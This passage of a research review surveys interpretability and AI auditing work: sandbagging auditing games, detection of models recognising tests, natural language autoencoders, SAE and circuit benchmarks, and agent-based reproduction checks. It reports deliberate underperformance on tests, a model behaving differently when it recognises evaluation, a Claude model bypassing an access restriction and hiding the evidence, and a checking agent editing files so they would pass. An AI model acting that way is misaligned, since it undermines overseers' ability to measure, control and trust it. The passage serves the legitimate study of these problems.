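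A related problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous skills and so could seem safer than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two that underperformed on purpose and three decoys that did not. Some of the decoys had distracting habits. After 160 hours, the investigating team had classified one of the five models correctly. It had accused all three decoys and missed one of the sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

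Linear probes for deception did better than reading the models' answers. They flagged one sandbagger on many of the tests, but they also flagged a model that was not sandbagging and only used double negatives, a habit its makers had added to cause confusion. A high AUC on ordinary examples of deception would not have revealed this weakness. The investigators tried SAEs only after they knew the answers, so those promising results are weak evidence of whether SAEs would have helped during the game. Both sandbaggers came from a single base model, so the contest is better evidence that audits can fail than of how often they fail.

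### Whether a model knows it is being tested

The best-known practical success of this kind is still the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model misbehaved more often when auditors suppressed its recognition of tests. Nanda opened a talk on his team's change of direction with this audit, which he said had influenced his thinking. The experiment tested whether the model's good behaviour depended on recognising tests, which is the right question for safety.

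Later audits have relied more on NLAs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report that the tool revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being evaluated but did not say so. They checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompts. Bazzani and Mossing describe two further uses. During the training of Opus 4.8, researchers found the model apparently reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview bypassed an access restriction and then removed the evidence, descriptions of its activations presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

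These are the kinds of finding that safety researchers want, and they are hard to check. An NLA has two parts. One turns an activation *h* into a description, and the other uses the description to build an estimate *ĥ* of the activation. Training reduces the error

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2$$

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that training on the error of an estimate made from a description does not penalise false additions. Suppose one description calls the user a suspicious examiner and another a suspicious customer. If both lead to the same estimate, they have the same error, so training does not favour the true one.

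*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that even an activation that reliably distinguishes tests from ordinary use may represent only that the prompt looks artificial or is laid out like a benchmark. Such a state would respond to the same manipulations as a belief about being tested. The X-ray example has the same problem, with the hospital as the confounding cue. To separate the two possibilities, researchers could compare realistic tests with artificial-looking requests from real users. If the description still mentions a test only when there is one, it becomes more plausible that the activation represents a belief about being tested.

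As with SAEs, better reconstruction in NLAs doesn't guarantee progress on these questions. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their measures improved early in training. Later, the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods a model had used to solve maths problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones near the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague.

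### From planted quirks to ordinary behaviour

Researchers usually have to plant a secret in the model for an auditing game, so that they can check the auditor's answer. This may make tools that examine a model's internals look more useful than they would be on ordinary mistakes. A secret added by narrow training often appears in the model's activations as a concept unrelated to the conversation, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. Ordinary mistakes more often come from something in the prompt, which does not stand out from the rest of the conversation.

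*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a short program with a function called randomNum(max, min), and it misstated the range of numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 answers. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had misled the model. The researchers collected many such cases and asked another model to predict, from the original conversation, whether a particular prompt edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as changing it if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moved by 15 or less.

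The predictor could also use one of three tools to read the model's activations: SAEs, NLAs or activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. None of them improved its predictions. This held for two models under study and for predictors from three companies, and an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings didn't change it. The tools usually revealed both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. The cause was explicit in the NLA's descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

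This result is hard for defenders of interpretability to dismiss. Everyone had the same conversation to read, the predictor had to guess the experiment's result without running it, and Marks himself supervised the study. But the researchers excluded steering and activation patching, because changing the model while it runs would come close to performing that experiment. The finding therefore doesn't count against the method used on Sonnet 4.5. Editing the prompt could also reveal the cause of every behaviour in the study, which may not be true of some concerns about a model's motives.

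Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In each one, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLAs' suggestions could still be correct, but asking a language model is an easier way to generate hypotheses. This weakens a possible defence of the tools, which is that they are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them.

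### Whether better data would be enough

Several of these experiments support the commenter's suggestion to Marks that enough effort on data might remove the need for interpretability. In the sandbagging contest, training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better for removing sandbagging than for detecting which models were doing it. Removal may be enough for someone who needs to know how dangerous a model could be. But Taylor and colleagues warn that models like theirs, which were trained to underperform until they see a password, may be easier to restore than models that underperform strategically.

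Editing prompts is also cheap, and a full investigation in Karvonen and colleagues' study cost one or two dollars. They then trained models on the results to predict how an edit would change the models' own behaviour. On new cases, the trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8. A different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour equally well, so the improvement seems to have come from the data and not from any special access a model has to its own workings.

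All this assumes that people can produce the situations that matter and that the model will behave naturally in them. But Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that leading models can recognise an evaluation and behave differently during one. If a model suspects nearly every test, adding similar tests may only give a more precise measure of how it behaves when suspicious. When the suspicion appears in the model's written reasoning, people can count it without interpretability, but they still need a way to find out what the model would do if it weren't suspicious. They could make the tests more realistic or suppress the suspicion inside the model.

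Written reasoning may also reveal less in future. Lindsey cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now chooses problems that could affect safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. The team wants to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and to anticipate how training will shape a model. It also investigates incidents such as cyberattacks by models on real systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

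Lindsey says these investigations often depend on two questions: what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and which features of the situation drove its decision. Karvonen and colleagues tested something close to the second question and found that reading activations added nothing to reading the conversation. An investigator who can rerun the incident with changes should do that first. The case for internal tools is stronger for the first question and for incidents that nobody can safely or exactly recreate, but mistaken descriptions are also hardest to detect in those cases. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic mostly hedges such findings in its published assessments of Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5.

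### What a fair test would need

A fair test should start with a decision an auditor has to make, such as whether a model is hiding an ability or whether its good behaviour would continue outside a test. The organisers need to know the answer but must keep it from the investigators. They can do this by planting a secret in the model, but they should plant secrets in several ways and mix in enough ordinary training data to avoid leaving artificial traces. They should also include some natural behaviours whose causes they have established by experiment.

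Some of the models in a benchmark should be safe. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, and a tool flags 90% of dangerous models but also 10% of safe ones. Among 1,000 models, it will flag 9 of the 10 dangerous ones and 99 of the 990 safe ones, so only about 8% of the models it flags will be dangerous. A test that includes only dangerous models can't reveal this. The safe models should also have unusual behaviors, like the double negatives that confused the probes.

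The number of models also matters. With five models, half of which have a hidden behaviour on average, guessing by coin toss will classify at least four correctly 19% of the time. With 40 models, it will classify at least 32 correctly less than once in 10,000 attempts. The models should differ in their hidden behaviour and training, because 40 near-copies would provide much less evidence.

Every team should get the same time, computing power and help with its tools, and should tune its settings on a separate group of models, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. The competitors should include a strong model that reads the same conversations, a search of any training data provided, prompts that get the model to talk, and edits to the situation. If the rules forbid one of these, the organisers should name a real case in which it would be unavailable. They should report results separately for models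 that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all.

Some investigators could receive readings from the wrong model without knowing it, to isolate what the internal evidence contributes. If they do as well as those with the real readings, the benefit came from extra prompting or the general suggestions any such tool provides. Investigators should also state how confident they are and predict what the model will do in situations they haven't seen. The organisers can then check those predictions, including the prediction that a supposedly safe model will keep behaving well.

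## How far benchmarks and published results can be trusted

Researchers have relied on benchmark scores and published findings to decide which interpretability tools deserve more work. But a score may depend mostly on chance or reward the wrong property, and a paper's conclusions may go further than its experiments or code support.

### What SAEBench measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAE designs, because most developers judged new designs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents (L0). In principle, an SAE of unlimited width could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, by having a separate latent for each activation, but this would explain nothing.

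The team trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. These include automatic interpretation, probes on a few latents, the Tokyo-to-Paris edit, absorption and the unlearning of hazardous biology. Another measure, loss recovered, shows how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

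Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction error, $H^*$ is its error when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and $H_0$ is its error when the activation is set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 10.0, the score is (10.0 − 3.2)/(10.0 − 3.0), or about 0.97.

The remaining two measures test whether an SAE keeps separate concepts in separate latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) automates the SHIFT experiment. It removes the latents most associated with a classifier's misleading cue and records how much the classifier improves. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one probe for each category. If removing the "nurse" latents lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the accuracy of the other professions' probes by 3, the score is 0.22, the difference between the two drops.

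At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, although they reconstructed activations less accurately than some other designs. No other design generally became better at separating concepts as the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. These results came from Gemma 2 2B, and the Matryoshka advantage on SCR did not appear on the much smaller Pythia 160M.

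### Scores that fall as SAEs improve

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested five of SAEBench's original scores and a newer one based on the 113 probing datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues had assembled. Chanin had helped develop SAEBench.

The first check was to run each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, so that any difference between runs was noise. If *s* is the standard deviation of the five scores, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about

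$$t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the gap is significant at the usual 5% level. The results for one Gemma Scope SAE included these:

| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo-to-Paris edit | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
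| Probing, original 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On TPP, a single run can't reliably distinguish an SAE that scores 0.09 from one that scores 0.17.

Chanin then followed four SAEs through training. A useful score should rise as an SAE learns, but SCR and TPP both fell when the test removed 500 latents. When it removed 10, the standard setting, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

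For the third check, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 planted features and compared each score with how closely the latents matched the true features. Probing scores rose with the quality of the match, with rank correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAEs were expected to learn. TPP's correlation was −0.03 at the standard setting. SCR's was 0.65 with 10 latents removed but −0.64 with 500. Chanin also built a perfect SAE from the true features, and SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

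Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. The synthetic results alone would be a weak basis for this, since SCR's correlation at the standard setting ranged from −0.10 to 0.90 across variations of the artificial data. But the falling scores during training came from a real language model, and they also support the recommendation. These scores aren't evidence against SHIFT itself, in which a person chooses the latents by their meaning.

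The other scores are noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and calculated 34 scores, counting different settings separately. Only seven showed differences between the variants that were clearly larger than chance would explain: four measures of reconstruction, two versions of the 113-dataset test, and the Tokyo-to-Paris edit. The variants may have been about equally good, in which case the other 27 scores were correct to show no clear difference. But developers often compare SAEs this similar, and if they train each one only once, one will still appear better, even though the difference may be due to chance.

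Two of the five wins for Matryoshka SAEs were on SCR and TPP, so the case for that design is weaker than it looked. The wins on probing, absorption and the Tokyo-to-Paris edit remain, although Chanin did not examine absorption and could not check the edit against planted features.

Repeated runs would reveal when an SAE ranks first by luck. Training every SAE three times takes three times as much compute, whereas adding datasets to a test takes less. Chanin thinks the number of datasets is one reason the 113-dataset test was the most reliable, since SCR and TPP use only two each.

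### Comparing methods with MIB

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing different kinds of interpretability method. It has two tracks and four main tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The five models are GPT-2 small, three newer language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and a small transformer trained to contain a known IOI circuit. Everyone uses the same altered prompts for activation patching, and a private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the answers.

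The first track is for finding circuits. Instead of judging one circuit, it asks each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. One of its two scores is

$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert \, dk$$

where $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a fraction *k* of the edges. Zero is best. If faithfulness is 1.2 for half the range and 0.8 for the other half, the average is a perfect 1, but the CMD is 0.2 because errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

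Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, where lower is better. EAP-IG, the gradient-based method that did best on average, scored between 0.00 and 0.22, much better than chance. Mueller and colleagues see this as evidence of real progress in the field.

The CMD formula gives little weight to small circuits, however, which are the ones people have some hope of understanding. A method whose circuits recovered none of the model's performance with up to 1% of the edges, but all of it with 2% or more, would have a CMD of only about 0.01. This may be one reason EAP-IG led the benchmark but did badly in the copying experiments on Pythia models.

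The second track tests methods for finding where a model represents one step of a calculation. In 17 + 25, for example, a model might record that it has to carry a one. If researchers replace that record with the one from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, the model's answer to 17 + 25 should change from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

The best method was distributed alignment search, which learns directions by training on the predicted effects. For the position of the correct answer in the science questions, it averaged 76% on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 63% for single numbers selected from the activation and 54% for selected SAE latents. Across the benchmark, SAE latents were generally no better than single numbers, which Mueller and colleagues compare with the poor results of SAEs on AxBench. No method found a convincing "carry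 the one" step, and the models may not have one.

In SAEBench, all the SAEs clearly beat single activation numbers at probing, which seems to contradict the MIB result. But SAEBench's probes could use only a few numbers, while the MIB methods could select many, so only the MIB methods could capture a concept spread over hundreds of numbers.

Later entries improved on these scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several circuit methods helped, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. In the other track, non-linear methods made large gains. Those gains should be read with caution, because a sufficiently flexible method might make almost any proposed step appear to be present. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work that raises this concern. A private test set guards against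 memorised answers but not this problem.

### Models with a known mechanism

Some benchmarks use models built from known programs, so the correct explanation of each model is known in advance. A tool called Tracr translates a program directly into a transformer's weights. The resulting models differ from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and none of their features are in superposition. A method could do well on them by exploiting the zeros.

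Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 more realistic models for *InterpBench*, 85 from such programs and one from a simplified IOI circuit. Training rewards correct answers, the effect the program predicts when researchers swap a component assigned to one of its steps, and no effect when they swap any other component. Earlier training of this kind left out the third condition, so supposedly irrelevant components could still affect the output.

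The models helped distinguish methods that had been hard to rank. On 16 of them, ACDC did significantly better than an older method of searching for components, and plain EAP did poorly. But each model performs a single task, so it has too few features to show superposition, one of the main difficulties in a real language model. The IOI model has six layers and activations of only 64 numbers.

Results from MIB show how badly a ranking can transfer. In these IOI results, the AUC is for telling true circuit edges from the others in the known model:

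| Method | Known circuit (AUC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small (CMD, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Exact patching did worse than random on the model with a known circuit but was the best method on GPT-2, so anyone who chose a method by its score on the known circuit would have rejected the one that worked best on GPT-2. Information flow routes, which looks for similarity between one component's output and another's input, tied with EAP-IG on the known circuit, but their scores were far apart on GPT-2. The two columns measure different things, so the difference between the models may not be the only cause of these changes.

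Researchers don't know for certain which algorithm a model has learned through ordinary training. They can force a model to learn a particular algorithm, but the result may not resemble an ordinarily trained model. Some version of this problem is hard to avoid, so tests on models with known algorithms are better for showing that a method fails than for showing that it works on ordinarily trained models.

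### Unstated assumptions in causal claims

A separate problem with published papers is that their experiments may not support their stated conclusions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that papers often fail to disclose their identification assumptions, which are the things that must be true for a result to support a particular causal claim.

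Suppose a researcher sets an attention head's output to zero, and the model's accuracy at naming a city's country falls from 90% to 40%. The researcher concludes that the head supplies the country. This assumes that accuracy fell only because that information was removed, not because later layers received unusual inputs. To test this, the researcher could replace the head's output with its output for another city in the same country. If accuracy stays near 90%, the conclusion is more plausible. If it falls to 40% again, either the head was contributing something else or the intervention itself disrupted the model.

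Lin and Liu carried out two audits, so summaries of their work give different numbers of papers. In the first, one person assessed ten selected papers in detail. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six partly discussed them. Five treated a measure such as faithfulness as causal support without stating the assumptions behind it, and three others did so partly. In the second audit, two people assessed 30 papers. None had such a section, and between 19 and 26 treated a measure as causal support in this way, depending on how the auditors resolved disagreements.

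The second audit adds less evidence than its size suggests, because its two assessors worked from abstracts and basic details such as the title and year. An abstract can hardly contain a section on assumptions. They also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

Some of the first audit's judgements are also debatable. In the original IOI paper, Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete, one of the assumptions on Lin and Liu's list, and reported that it failed the hardest version of the test. The audit nevertheless records the paper as having no test that could have proved it wrong.

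The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and how the experiment supports it. In the main text, authors would list their assumptions, what evidence would count against each, and how the conclusion would change if one were false. These disclosures would expose claims that go beyond their experiments, but not programming mistakes. They would require some space and perhaps an extra experiment. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they could produce boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for testable assumptions.

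### Agents that rerun the experiments

Reviewers rarely have time to run a paper's code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents to do it. The agents read the report, run the code, try to reproduce the results without seeing the report, and test whether the findings hold for new examples or another model. They answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the planned method matches the one in the code.

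The team tried the system on 30 interpretability projects. AI agents produced 20 of them, ten replicating known work and ten addressing open questions, and people wrote the other ten. Human judges using the same checklists agreed with the system more than 80% of the time. When the system could not run code, agreement fell to about 45%. The system caught 67 of the 87 failures that the judges found and reported 51 that the judges missed.

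Some of the failures were serious. One AI-written report on indirect object identification (IOI) said the evidence strongly supported its circuit, although the circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's performance. Another gave a correlation of 0.66, but the agents got 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which was not disclosed. One of the human projects was missing the code for two of its published experiments.

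More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check. This figure does not estimate the failure rate for published papers, because AI agents produced two thirds of the projects and the failures included errors that those agents later fixed in the same notebook. Not all 51 extra issues are important, and the system often objected to repeated code that the human judges considered harmless. It also recorded a failure if any one of three runs found one, which catches more problems but raises more false alarms. The human judges were three of the paper's authors, and only one judged each project.

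The agents took less than half an hour on most AI-written projects and about an hour on human-written ones, compared with an average of 2.2 hours for a person. But the agents need supervision. In early trials, an agent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass. The judges also found 20 failures that the system missed. In one, an effect reported as an average over several tasks came from only one of them.

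### Two papers and a third

Rerunning the code can't settle a disagreement between two papers whose code works. Lan and colleagues give the example of small networks trained to combine operations such as shuffles. Two successive shuffles of five cards are equivalent to a single shuffle, which the network has to identify. A 2023 paper concluded that such networks represent shuffles as matrices and multiply them. A 2024 paper on the same task concluded that they sort shuffles into families called cosets.

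In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure missing from both papers. The first paper's matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors. Shuffles that send a given vector to the same place form a family of the kind the second paper describes, so each paper had described part of the same mechanism.

They tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network without trying every input. For shuffles of five items, this was three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. The test is unusually strict, but the new explanation may also be incomplete, since more than half of the networks did not reach the 95% guarantee.

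Lan and colleagues want reviewing to continue after publication. They propose a public platform for replications, negative results and criticisms, where researchers would also debate guidelines and revise them as evidence accumulates. The platform would record which results each claim depends on and alert followers if one of those results failed. Such information is easily lost at present. For example, someone retested the IOI circuit with a different method and found it recovered only a fraction of the original effect, but reported this in a comment on a forum post.

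The platform would catch errors found after peer review and conflicts between papers that nobody has compared. It might not have helped much with the shuffling networks, where the conflict was already public and the solution required new mathematics. It would also need many volunteers for work that brings little career credit. Lan and colleagues hope public records of people's reviews and replications would bring them more credit, but they have not yet recruited users.

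### Whether strict rules would slow exploration

Each of these reforms could discourage early work. A researcher might abandon an unusual SAE because it scores badly, even though it reveals something on inspection. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their benchmark misses such insights, and they advise against combining its scores into one number. Lin and Liu's rule is less restrictive because it applies only to causal claims, so someone exploring a model can still describe a pattern and say that its cause is unknown.

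Checks by AI agents suit finished work better than exploratory work. Exploratory code is often messy, and asking whether a result is statistically significant makes little sense before there is a hypothesis to test. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that checklists of yes-or-no questions handle mixed evidence poorly. Running the checks only when researchers submit a result for publication would avoid most of these problems.

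Lan and colleagues respond that guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that starting early would expose disagreements while the field is still small enough to organise. They also argue that general techniques such as activation patching and steering are likely to last, in reply to the complaint that methods change too quickly. A platform that accepts partial and negative results could even help exploratory researchers, who often have nowhere to publish them.

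The risk is greater when a guideline requires a particular measurement. Lan and colleagues imagine an audit of a medical model in which they reject a study for measuring the probability of the answer "urgent" instead of its margin over the alternative. Mueller and colleagues also prefer the margin, but say that no choice is perfect because the measure partly defines the task. SCR had been part of the standard SAE benchmark for more than a year before Chanin showed how badly it could fail. If journals had required good SCR scores during that time, developers would have had a reason to make their SAEs worse.
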